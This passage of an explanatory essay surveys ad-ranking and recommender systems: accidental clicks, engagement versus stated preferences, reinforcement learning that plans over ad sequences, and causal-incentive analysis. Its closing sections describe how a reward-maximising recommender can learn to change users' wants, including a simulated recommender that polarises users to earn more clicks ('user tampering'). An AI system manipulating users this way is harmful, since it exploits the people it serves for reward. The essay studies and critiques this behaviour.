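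Some people click more ads than others. In the advertising data used in *The Privacy-Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization* (2026), people who had clicked more ads in the past were more likely to click the next one. Click rates also fell as people saw more ads, and the earliest quarter of displays brought nearly half of all clicks. Habit or lasting differences between people might explain the repeat clicking. Either way, frequent clickers supply a disproportionate share of the positive examples, and a model can predict clicks well by learning who clicks without learning much about what they want.

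Some clicks are accidental. In *You Must Have Clicked on this Ad by Mistake!*, Tolomei, Lalmas and colleagues (2018) measured how long people stayed on an advertiser's page after clicking an ad from Yahoo's network. On one page the times fell into three clusters, and the researchers classed the clicks in the shortest, around 1.8 seconds, as accidental. The other two clusters came from people who meant to click but soon left and people who stayed. Those who went on to convert typically spent 308 seconds on the page, compared with 26 seconds for everyone else.

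Kaplan and Shtoff (2023), in *Unbiased Filtering Of Accidental Clicks in Verizon Media Native Advertising*, studied the same network some years later and counted a click as accidental if the visit lasted under three seconds. By that rule, 4.2% of all clicks and 6.4% of smartphone clicks were accidental. The true share may be higher, because the network had timed only 13% of clicks and the calculation treats the rest as intentional. They also compared two campaigns in the same position on one site. One had a click rate 46% higher than the other's but an accidental click rate only 6% higher. Accidental clicks depend mainly on the page and the device, so they carry almost no information about the ad.

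Deleting accidental clicks from the training data makes a model underestimate what an ad will earn, because advertisers pay for those clicks too. The ad then loses auctions it should have won. Tolomei and colleagues reported that deletion raised the click-through rate by 3.9% and revenue by 0.2%. According to Kaplan and Shtoff, the company nevertheless did not adopt it, because the model won too few auctions in live tests. Their method still labels each intentional click 1, but it labels every other display with the estimated chance of an accidental click in that situation, instead of 0. This keeps the expected number of clicks about right. Revenue rose by 1.18%.

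Accidental clicks are bad for users, advertisers and the platform, so the platform has good commercial reasons to correct for them. Impulsive clicks are a harder problem because the person meant to click.

### Two selves and one stream of behaviour

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces its model of people on online platforms with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who judges by behaviour will refill the bowl, though the guest may be hoping that someone takes it away. Refilling a bowl of salad might be exactly right, but the host sees an empty bowl in both cases.

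In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account what the impulsive self will do there. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective self's gains and losses as the user's welfare.

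Let *v* be the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested, and *w* the value of spending the same time elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self remains interested with probability *s*. Each item hooks the impulsive self with probability *m*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its moreishness. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − *s*) items on average and gains *v* − *w* from each. After that, the user stays only as long as every item hooks the impulsive self. This adds *m*/(1 − *m*) items on average, and each costs the user *w*. Therefore:

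session length = 1/(1 − *s*) + *m*/(1 − *m*)

welfare = (*v* − *w*)/(1 − *s*) − *w* × *m*/(1 − *m*)

If welfare would be negative, the reflective self keeps the user away, and both quantities are zero. In the table, only moreishness changes, while *v* is 1.5, *w* is 1 and *s* is 0.9.

| Moreishness (*m*) | Items the reflective self wants | Further items | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
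| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | – | – | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that measured only session length would see steady progress down the table and settle on 15 items, where the user gains nothing by visiting. If it went further, the user would abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the longest sessions leave the user with zero welfare, whatever numbers are chosen.

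Better content could also produce an average session of 15 items. This happens if *m* is 0 and *s* rises to 0.933, but welfare is then 7.5. The platform cannot tell from session lengths alone which of these changes it has made.

Moreish content can also be more enjoyable. Suppose that *v* is 1.5 + 0.4*m*, so that both selves get more out of moreish items. As *m* increases, welfare rises from 5 to a peak of 6 at *m* = 0.5, where sessions last 11 items. Welfare then falls as sessions keep lengthening, and reaches zero when they last about 18.6 items. Higher engagement therefore indicates higher welfare only up to *m* = 0.5.

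Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately leave out the profit motive. The platform in their model is meant to make its users happy, and it goes wrong because it assumes that people do what they want. An ad-funded platform also has more space to sell in a session of 15 items than in one of 10, whichever self prolonged it. The model assumes that the reflective self is right about what is good for the person. It also concerns a stream of posts rather than ads, and the closest parallel in advertising is probably the impulse purchase.

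### What people engage with and what they say they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's ranking algorithm in February 2023 to measure how far engagement departs from what people want. They recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the ten that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown first, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. The users then rated each tweet, in random order, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The audit covered only ordinary tweets, not ads.

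The table gives the difference between the engagement-based feed and the chronological one in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings vary.

| Users' ratings of the tweets | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
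| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, the algorithm did slightly better than the chronological feed at showing people what they said they wanted. Its advantage was much larger when measured by behaviour. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop with specialists from seven platforms, cites a long-running Twitter experiment in which users with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. On politics, what people said they wanted was the opposite of what their behaviour suggested.

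Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by what the person had said they wanted. The new feeds were less angry and less partisan, mostly because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit captured their feeds at a single moment.

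A more recent study suggests that the kind of engagement matters. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values expressed in posts in their feeds. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30 (1 would be a perfect match). Posts the algorithm promoted tended to conflict somewhat with their values (−0.15). The mismatch was clear for Democrats (−0.23) and close to zero for Republicans (−0.04).

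Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies barely correlated with them (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), probably because people often reply to argue. Yet under X's published weights, a predicted reply counts up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues think the algorithm may therefore learn to show people more of what they object to. They have not tested this experimentally, and their data on individual engagement come from only 149 people.

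Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The participants blamed the algorithm for putting engagement ahead of quality. When asked to build a feed for an imaginary person, they chose better sources than an engagement-maximising feed offered and found the result more satisfying. The study can't show how many people have this gap between stated preferences and behaviour, because the researchers selected participants who had it.

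These three studies all covered organic posts. Ads might differ in either direction, because people rarely reply to a shoe ad out of political anger but also rarely choose to follow a shoe shop's ads.

### The case for trusting behaviour

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, and problems with surveys partly justify this. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had often found that users answered significantly differently when asked whether a post angered them than when asked whether it would anger others. On five-point scales, people rarely gave a score below 4. Platforms can survey users about only a tiny fraction of displays, so they must predict the other answers. One platform said the correlation between its predictions and people's real answers was typically about 0.2.

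Settings are also a form of stated preference, and they depend heavily on the default. Cunningham and colleagues quote a 2021 internal Meta document from a court case, which reports that only 0.72% of people hid like counts on posts when they had to switch the option on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

People also describe their interests incompletely. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), a study of 698 news readers, the category that a reader clicked most was among their stated interests in 77% of cases. Shuffling the lists of interests among readers would still have given a match in 62%. A platform that relied only on stated interests would have missed much of the variety in what people read.

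Behaviour also includes much more than clicks. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and viewing time. Clicks fell at first, but more users kept coming back in the long run. In an experiment, Facebook gave a random group of users weaker protection against low-quality posts, including clickbait and links to pages full of ads. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. Cunningham and colleagues note that experiments used to decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks. An experiment that short could easily have favoured the clickbait.

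The two-selves model supports the use of return visits, because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. But a visit shows only that the person expects to gain something, not how much. In the table, the user comes back whether welfare is 1 or 5. People presumably think harder about purchases than about clicks, because purchases cost money, but they can still buy on impulse.

Platforms already combine behaviour with what people tell them. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were using surveys about individual posts. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks people how well a video matches their interests. When Meta's earlier rules classed a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test with more than 10 million users, low ratings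 fell by 6.8% and engagement rose by 5.2%.

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked people on a large social media platform how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. They collected about 199,000 answers from 18 countries to this and two other survey questions. The stated intention to return predicted the next day's visits better than the other questions or engagement did. But the researchers were looking for a question that predicted return visits. Used this way, people's answers improve the forecast of their behaviour but provide little independent check on whether the behaviour is good for them.

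Negative feedback is rarer than positive feedback but often more informative. Meta has found that some people like a post and then ask to see less of the same. Cunningham and colleagues also report an internal Facebook analysis from 2022, which found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Adding predicted dislikes to the ranking still caused a 3.3% rise in a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time, and an 8–10% fall in viral inflammatory content.

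For ads, the main signals of this kind are hiding and closing. Instagram's ad ranking uses data on hidden ads, as described earlier, and Kaplan and Shtoff mention a change to Yahoo's auction meant to reduce how many ads people close. These signals mostly record annoyance with an ad when it appears. If a countdown clock hurries someone into buying shoes and he regrets it a week later, he hasn't hidden or closed the ad, and the system keeps training on his purchase as a success.

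## What changes when the system plans over a sequence of ads?

The systems described so far choose each ad based on what is likely to follow that one display. But a woman who opens an app every evening may see a hundred ads in a week, and the ones she sees on Monday can affect what she does on Thursday. A system that plans ahead will show an ad that earns little on Monday if that ad tends to come before a profitable Thursday. A contextual bandit can't do this because it treats each display as a separate problem.

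### Adding up future rewards

Reinforcement learning treats the woman's week as a series of steps. At each step, the state *s* is the platform's summary of her, which might include her age, her recent clicks and the ads she has already seen. The platform takes an action *a* by showing her an ad, and it receives a reward *r*. The transition probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the chance that her next state will be *s′* if the platform shows ad *a* in state *s*.

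A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.8 and each step is a day, a purchase tomorrow counts for 80% as much as a purchase today, and one the day after for 64%. The value of showing ad *a* in state *s* is the expected total of these discounted rewards, assuming that the platform goes on choosing ads by its usual policy:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

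The Bellman equation splits this long sum into the next reward and everything after it:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × *V*(*s′*)

Here *r*(*s*, *a*) is the expected immediate reward, *V*(*s′*) is the value of the next state, and the sum runs over all the states she might move to. The equation lets a system learn from one step at a time, because it can use its current estimate of the next state's value in place of the rewards that come later.

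Suppose the platform has two ads to choose from and looks only one step ahead.

| Ad | Expected reward now | Expected reward at the next step | Total with γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.09 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.10 |

A system that considers only the current display shows A, while one that plans shows B. The two ads tie when γ is 0.6, so a planning system with a lower γ would also show A.

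Ad B might be a guide to running shoes that helps the woman find a pair that suits her, which she buys the next day, or a countdown offer that gets her into the habit of buying things she later regrets. The sum is the same for both ads if each leads to a state worth 0.10.

The state is the platform's record of her, so it could become more valuable just because the record improved, without any change in her. Suppose half the people in her starting state want shoes and half want a frying pan, and that each has a 10% chance of buying if they see the right ad and none if they see the wrong one. A platform that can't tell them apart averages 0.05 purchases per ad, whichever ad it shows. If ad B shows both products and the platform records which picture she looks at for longer, it can show her the right ad next time and average 0.10.

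### Meta's long-term value system

*Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Bhandari and colleagues, May 2023) describes in detail how a system at Meta planned inside a large ad auction. The system served about 2 billion people a day. Its state included each person's demographic information, a summary of their past interactions with the system's recommendations, and interests inferred from their other activity on the platform. Each step lasted a day, and the reward was 1 for a conversion and 0 for anything else.

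The system learned *Q* with SARSA, a method named after the contents of each training example: state, action, reward, next state, next action. Suppose a man saw an ad for a tent on Monday and didn't buy it. He next appeared in the log on Wednesday, when he saw an ad for a camping stove. If the network's current estimate of the value of showing him the stove ad is 0.10, training moves its estimate for the tent ad towards 0 + 0.8² × 0.10, or 0.064. If he hadn't come back within about two weeks, the target would have been 0. The tent ad therefore gets credit for his return and for how likely he was to buy when he returned, whether or not it affected either.

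Meta kept 15 days of each person's history and used a discount factor of about 0.8, so a reward 15 days away counted for about 3% as much as an immediate one. It retrained the network every 12 hours on about 300 million examples.

Meta did not let *Q* choose the ads on its own. The existing auction ranked each ad by *f*, its bid multiplied by its predicted conversion rate. The new system ranked ads by

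(1 − α) × *f* + α × *Q*,

with α set to 0.96. This looks as if *Q* decides almost everything, but *f* is an amount of money and *Q* is a number of conversions, so the two are on different scales. The researchers chose α so that *Q* would contribute less than 8% of the score. Suppose two ads have *f* values of 100 and 98, and *Q* values of 0.25 and 0.35. The first scores 0.04 × 100 + 0.96 × 0.25 = 4.24, and the second scores 0.04 × 98 + 0.96 × 0.35 = 4.26. The second ad wins, although the old auction would have picked the first. If its *f* had been 90, it would have lost. *Q* mostly decides close auctions.

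Xu and colleagues prove that such a change can't reduce long-run conversions if the *Q* values are exact. Whenever the new score picks a different ad, that ad must have a lower *f* than the old auction's winner, so it can only have won by having a higher *Q*, which means more expected conversions over time.

Meta tested the system for six weeks on 40 million users, with another 40 million as a control group. The new system produced between 4% and 10% more conversions from about the same number of displays. This is strong evidence that adding *Q* raised recorded conversions, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from planning. *Q* includes the chance of a conversion today and, unlike *f*, ignores the bid, so adding it would favour ads with high conversion rates and low bids even if the system ignored future conversions. A third group with γ set to 0 would have separated this effect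 from the effect of planning, but the experiment compared the new system only with the existing auction.

The evidence on organic recommendations has a similar gap. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the published tests of a well-known YouTube recommender from 2019 never isolated the effect of accounting for later rewards.

Xu and colleagues write that a good policy earns long-run conversions by "transitioning users to states with a higher propensity to convert". Read literally, this means changing people so that they buy more. In their model, though, people's demographics and outside interests develop independently of the ads, and an ad can change a user's state only through the record of how that user has responded to recommendations. This assumption simplifies the mathematics, but it isn't evidence that ads leave people's interests unchanged.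 The training target would reward a real change in interests that led to more conversions, just as it rewards a change in the response record that does so.

The researchers were already working on horizons of up to 60 days. The longer the horizon, the longer it takes to measure whether the system's choices worked. *DMRL* (2026) reports that long-term rewards in advertising often arrive days after a change, which makes training on them directly impractical. It instead predicts the long-term reward from short-term signals, with one part of the predictor common to all users and another that varies between groups. This works as long as the short-term signals keep the same relationship to the long-term result. In Facebook's clickbait experiment, an early rise in use gave way to a decline, which a predictor trained on more ordinary changes could easily have failed to predict.

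### Which systems act on the user over time?

Reinforcement learning now has several other uses in advertising, many of which do not involve planning what will happen to a person. Horizon, Facebook's platform for building reinforcement learning systems, includes a check for whether planning could help. As Rawat describes it, the software looks for a feature of the state that both responds to the system's actions and predicts reward. If it finds none, planning offers no benefit and a bandit is sufficient.

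Ads within a single session can pass this test. Rafieian (2022), in *Optimizing User Engagement through Adaptive Ad Sequencing*, studied an advertising network for mobile apps in a large Asian country, where a new ad appeared every minute. He trained models to predict how likely a person was to click each ad and how likely they were to leave the app after seeing it. He then worked backwards from the last display of a session, where the best ad is the one with the highest click chance. At the display before that, an ad's value is its click chance plus the expected value of the last display, and so on back to the start.

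The resulting policy would have earned 5.76% more clicks per session than one that always showed the ad with the highest click chance. Sessions were only 0.2% longer, so nearly all of the gain came from people clicking a larger share of the ads they saw. The policy showed a greater variety of ads and, towards the end of a session, left longer gaps before repeating one. Much of this planning seems to have been meant to keep people from getting bored. Rafieian estimated these gains from logs held out from the training data and didn't test the policy on live users. The estimates are more credible than most of this kind because the network's auction chose winners partly at random, so the logs contained many different sequences.

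Alibaba went further and tried to infer what stage of a purchase each person had reached. *Learning to Infer User Hidden States for Online Sequential Advertising* (Peng, Jin and colleagues, 2020) assumes that shoppers on its Taobao app move between a few hidden states, that these states affect how shoppers behave, and that ads can move shoppers from one state to another. The algorithm searched for the states and transition probabilities that best fitted the logs. It stopped at three states because adding more barely improved the fit. The researchers then named each state based on its typical record. The table shows displays and clicks for items in one category, in two sections of the app.

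| Label | Displays in "Good Items" | Clicks in "Good Items" | Displays in "Guess What You Like" | Users who start here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 2.2 | 0.06 | about 0 | 73% |
| Search | 3.6 | 0.19 | 1.9 | 24% |
| Interest | 8.4 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 3% |

The system could raise, lower or leave unchanged an item's ranking score, and its reward was the advertiser's revenue minus the cost of the ads. Averaged over these actions, a shopper in the awareness state had a 15% chance of moving to the search state at each step and a 13% chance of moving to the interest state. In one typical case, the system kept promoting the same kind of dress after the third display until the shopper reached the search state, where rewards were higher.

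These labels are based on counts of displays, clicks and switches between sections, although they sound like a theory of the shopper's mind. The system determines many of the displays, so if it shows her the same kind of dress eight times, her record will look more like the interest state, whatever she thinks of the dress.

Planning seemed to increase the return on advertising spending. In a simulator that Peng and colleagues trained on real behaviour, their method's return was 2% higher than with manual bidding when γ was 0.1, and 20% higher when γ was 0.9. A contextual bandit's return was 8% higher than with manual bidding. In a live test on 9.2 million users in the autumn of 2019, their method's return was 9.75% higher than with a production system that optimised immediate rewards, and Alibaba put the method into use.

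A platform can also plan how many ads to show. *Session-Level Dynamic Ad Load Optimization using Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that sets a high or low number of ads for each visit to products such as News Feed. More ads bring in money immediately, but the data showed that after a visit with many ads, people read fewer ordinary posts and took longer to come back. The reward was therefore a weighted sum of advertising revenue and engagement, with a discount factor of 0.8.

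Meta previously used a T-learner, a causal method that trains one model on sessions with many ads and another on sessions with few, then takes the difference between their predictions as the effect of showing more ads. Liu and colleagues found that this worked poorly because the number of ads in earlier sessions affected both the user's current behaviour and the features the models relied on, so they added the earlier decisions to the state. They scored each method on how well it found the sessions where extra ads would bring the most revenue for the least lost engagement. The T-learner scored 0.60, while their method scored 0.96 with γ set to 0, which means no planning, and 1.14 with γ set to 0.8. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came without planning.

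In a live test, Meta cut the number of ads by about 0.5%. Removing them from sessions chosen at random lowered the total value of the ads by 0.25%. When the system chose the sessions, the value hardly changed, and people spent about 0.1% more time in the app. Planning benefited users a little here because the reward gave some weight to whether they stayed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025) describes a Pinterest system that adjusts the formula that ranks ads. When its reward was based on revenue alone, revenue rose, generally at the expense of engagement.

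Some platforms also pay people to watch ads. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that decides how large an incentive each user gets. At the same overall cost, net profit per user rose by 7.72%, and people saw 1.44% more ads. The researchers found no significant change in the long-term measures they monitored, though the test could have missed a small effect.

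Other systems apply the same mathematics to advertising campaigns and don't plan a person's future. In Meta's automatic bidding, as Rawat describes it, each campaign is one sequence, and the state describes the campaign and its competitors. The system learns offline, adjusting a couple of dozen numbers in an existing bidding rule. *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a bidder that chooses one of nine combinations of settings for each campaign once a day. The bidder's discount factor is 0, so it doesn't plan ahead even for the campaign.

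In generative ad recommendation, a "sequence" is the series of codes that identifies a single ad, rather than a series of ads, and the user does nothing between steps. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that serves over 400 million users of the Chinese video app Kuaishou. The system generates each ad's codes one after another, as a language model generates words, and its reward is the expected revenue from the ads on the current list. Tencent's *UniVA* (2026) also learns a value for each partial identifier, which improved results in a five-day test on WeChat Channels in March 2026.

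| System | What it chooses | What comes next in the sequence | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's long-term value system (Xu and colleagues) | An ad | The same person's next visit | 4–10% more conversions |
| App network (Rafieian) | An ad | The next minute of the session | 5.76% more clicks, estimated from logs |
| Taobao (Peng and colleagues) | An item's ranking score | The same person's next request | 9.75% higher return on spending |
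| Meta's ad load (Liu and colleagues) | Many or few ads | The same person's next session | Almost no loss of ad value from 0.5% fewer ads |
| Meta's bidder (Rawat) | Settings of a bidding rule | The campaign's next minute | 0.17% on Meta's performance measure |
| Pinterest's bidder (Zhou and colleagues) | Settings of a bidding rule | Nothing (γ = 0) | 0.25% lower cost per click |
| Kuaishou (Xue and colleagues) | An ad | The next code in the ad's identifier | Up to 4.2% more revenue |

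Only the first four rows describe systems that plan around a person's later behaviour. They look ahead between a few minutes and two weeks, which is short compared with the time most lasting habits take to form. Rawat finds that companies across industries usually confine reinforcement learning to a narrow part of an existing system, and that it typically improves on a well-tuned predecessor by 1% or 2%. The larger figures in the table may partly reflect weaker predecessors, and companies have little reason to publish failures.

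### Do planning systems lack a causal model?

Part of the disagreement is about the word "model". Rawat explains that for an economist, a model describes people's preferences, beliefs and constraints. In reinforcement learning, a model is the transition probabilities and rewards, which predict what will follow each action. Meta's 2023 system had neither kind of model. It learned *Q* directly from the log, without separately predicting the user's next state. Alibaba's system estimated transitions, so it had a model in the reinforcement learning sense, though not in the economist's.

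A transition model can contain quite a lot of causal structure. *Learning Personalized Ad Impact via Contextual Reinforcement Learning under Delayed Rewards* (Cheng, Zhao and Xu, 2025) proposes a bidding system that separately estimates how much a person would buy without any ads, how much a first ad adds, and how the effect of another ad depends on the time since the last one. A repeated ad can reinforce the earlier one or tire the person out, and its effect can peak days later. The system does much more than predict clicks, because it also estimates what would happen without the ad. But Cheng and colleagues have tested it only in simulations, and it does not explain why a second ad tires one person and persuades another.

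A platform can gain causal knowledge through exploration, even without a model of either kind. If it chooses once at random between ads A and B and then returns to its usual policy, the difference in purchases over the next two weeks is the effect of that one choice. This effect includes every way the ad affected purchases, whether by informing people, annoying them or giving them a habit.

Random choices also reveal less about long sequences than about single ads. Rawat shows this with a simulated shop that offers discounts of 0% to 25%. Customers come to expect the average discount they have seen, and they buy less when an offer falls short of it. The most profitable policy is never to offer a discount, because customers then stop expecting one. But if the shop picks every discount at random, the expected discount stays near the middle of the range, and the log contains almost no customers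 who expect no discount. An estimate of *Q* from that log was useless for ranking six possible policies (its rankings had a correlation of −0.04 with the true ones). With a log from seven different past policies, the correlation rose to 0.70. For the same reason, mixing a few random ads into everyone's feed would reveal little about what happens to someone who sees only countdown offers for a month.

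When the logs contain no exploration, *Q* inherits their confounding. If the state leaves out a user's upcoming camping trip, training will credit a tent ad with purchases that the trip caused. Meta's live test could show that the whole system raised conversions, but not that any particular *Q* value was right.

Models that learn to continue a sequence can make a further mistake about their own actions. Ortega and colleagues illustrate it in *Shaking the foundations* with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert learns that whichever box is opened contains the prize, which is correct as a prediction about the expert. But if the model chooses a box itself, without knowing where the prize is, it will still predict a prize with certainty, when the true chance is one half.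 This happens because it treats its own choice as evidence of the prize's location, which only the expert knew.

The same thing could happen with ads. Suppose an old system had data on shopping baskets and showed a coupon to people whose baskets were full. A new model trained on the old system's log, but without the basket data, would learn that purchases follow coupons. If it showed a coupon to someone with an empty basket, it would predict a purchase and choose the next ads as if the basket were full.

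The remedy is to treat the system's own action as an intervention, which gives no information about the user, and to learn only from the user's response. Ortega and colleagues compared this approach with treating actions as evidence, using a model that played a row of slot machines by imitating an expert who knew which machine was best. In one run, the model that treated its own choices as evidence played the wrong machine 19 times out of 20. The model that treated them as interventions moved towards the best machine in all three runs.

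Standard reinforcement learning already handles actions in this way, so the criticism does not apply to a system like Meta's, although confounding does. The criticism is more relevant to generative ad systems. Kuaishou's model first learns from logged data, much of it produced by other systems. It also predicts the revenue of the ad it has just generated, much as the model in the example predicts the contents of the box it has just opened. How serious the error is depends on the model's inputs, and it disappears if they include everything the earlier systems used to choose ads.

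Even without all these errors, a *Q* value would not include the path by which an ad has its effect, which matters when conditions change. Suppose the guide to running shoes and the countdown offer both have a value of 0.10, and a regulator then bans countdown clocks. The guide would keep its value, but ads that relied on the habit of hurrying would lose theirs. The platform couldn't tell from the two values which ads those are, so it would have to collect new data.

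*Beyond Action Imitation* (2026) tries to supply the missing reasons by building a simulator of people who see ads, for use in developing advertising systems. For each ad, the simulator outputs whether the person skips, clicks, converts or gives negative feedback, along with the reasons, the evidence for them in the person's past behaviour, and a satisfaction score from 1 to 4. This comes closer to representing why people click than anything else described here, but the evidence is still a record of behaviour. Given Bob's three clicks on articles about student politics, such a simulator could give an interest in politics as his reason, and nothing in his record would contradict it.

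## Can a system with no model of people learn to manipulate them?

A system that plans over a sequence of ads could learn to favour countdown offers because people who see them buy more over the following week. If the offers work by getting people used to buying in a hurry, the system is increasing sales by changing its users, even though it has no representation of hurry, habit or regret.

The argument that this can happen has three premises:

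1. The system's reward depends on what the user does later, such as buying shoes on Thursday.
2. The ads it chooses affect what the user wants, and through that what the user does later.
3. Training credits each choice with the rewards that come after it.

If all three are true, an ad that turns someone into a more profitable customer will get a higher value than an otherwise equal ad that doesn't, and training will make the system show it more often. The system can learn this without a model of why the ad works, as long as it has enough experience to find that some sequences of ads earn more than others. Meta's long-term value system fits the premises about reward and training, since its *Q* values add up conversions over about two weeks. Most of the disagreement is about how much ads and recommendations change what people want, and whether training could detect the change.

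### Reading an incentive from a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, worked out how to find such incentives with a drawing called a causal influence diagram. A square stands for the system's decision, a diamond for its reward, and circles for the other quantities that matter. Arrows run from causes to their direct effects, and an arrow into the decision means that the system can observe that quantity before it chooses. For the countdown offer, the important chain is:

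ad on Monday → what the woman wants on Thursday → purchase on Thursday → reward

The system has an instrumental control incentive on what a user wants if influencing those wants is a means of getting reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the quantity being influenced (here, the user's wants), to the reward.

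One example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. It would gain from setting the opinions users held before they arrived, but its choice of posts can't affect those opinions, so it has no incentive to try. Its choice can affect the opinions users hold after reading the posts, and those opinions affect clicks, so it can have an incentive to change them. For instance, if emotional users are easier to predict, posts that stir up strong emotions would raise the click rate.

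The formal definition uses an imaginary mixture of two situations. Let *U* be the total reward and *X* what the woman wants on Thursday. Let *X*_d be what she would have wanted if the system had shown her some other ad *d*, and *U*_(*X*_d) the reward if her wants were *X*_d but everything else went on as it actually did. There is an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy and given what the system observed,

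E[*U*_(*X*_d)] ≠ E[*U*],

where E stands for the expected value. Suppose the best policy shows her the countdown offer and expects 0.12 purchases from her in total. Now imagine that she saw the offer, but that by Thursday she wanted only what she would have wanted after reading a guide to running shoes. If the expected total falls to 0.10, the offer earns part of its reward by changing what she wants. If the total stays at 0.12, the offer earns all of it in other ways.

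A system has no incentive to cause an effect that never influences its reward. If an offer made a user anxious, but her anxiety didn't affect what she bought, the system would have no incentive to make her anxious, though it might still do so.

The diagram can't show how strong an incentive is. It looks the same whether hurried habits add one purchase in ten or one in ten million. The incentives it shows also depend on which arrows somebody included. For example, a diagram of the model behind Meta's long-term value system would show no incentive to change people's outside interests, because the model has no arrow from the ads to those interests.

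### A recommender that polarised its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans drew this kind of diagram for news and social media recommenders trained by reinforcement learning. They regard chains that pass only through the record of a user's behaviour as harmless, because designers want the system to bring about more clicks. The chain they worry about passes through the user's hidden interests and opinions, and they call its use user tampering. They give two definitions, which separate what a system could learn from what it does:

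- Tampering is *learnable* if the system can influence the user's hidden interests at some step and would raise its expected reward by doing so.
- A system *exploits* tampering if, in at least one state, it makes a different recommendation from the one that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences.

User tampering differs from the better-known problem of reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the rule that calculates its reward. In user tampering, the rule stays as the designers wrote it and every click is real, so an engineer who checked the reward for errors would find none.

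To test whether a learner would use tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The recommender gets a reward of 1 for every click. The table shows how likely each of the five kinds of user is, at the start, to click an article.

| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
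|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Each time a left-wing user gets a right-wing article, their chance of clicking left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users, while centrists don't change. No click chance can rise above 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from 2018 field research by Bail and colleagues, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

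The recommender has no access to these click chances. Its state is six counts, recording how many articles it has recommended from each source and how many of those the user has clicked. It learns by a simple form of Q-learning that keeps a separate estimate of *Q* for every action in every state. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose this form because it provably approaches the best policy. The discount factor is 0.999, so late clicks count almost as much as early ones.

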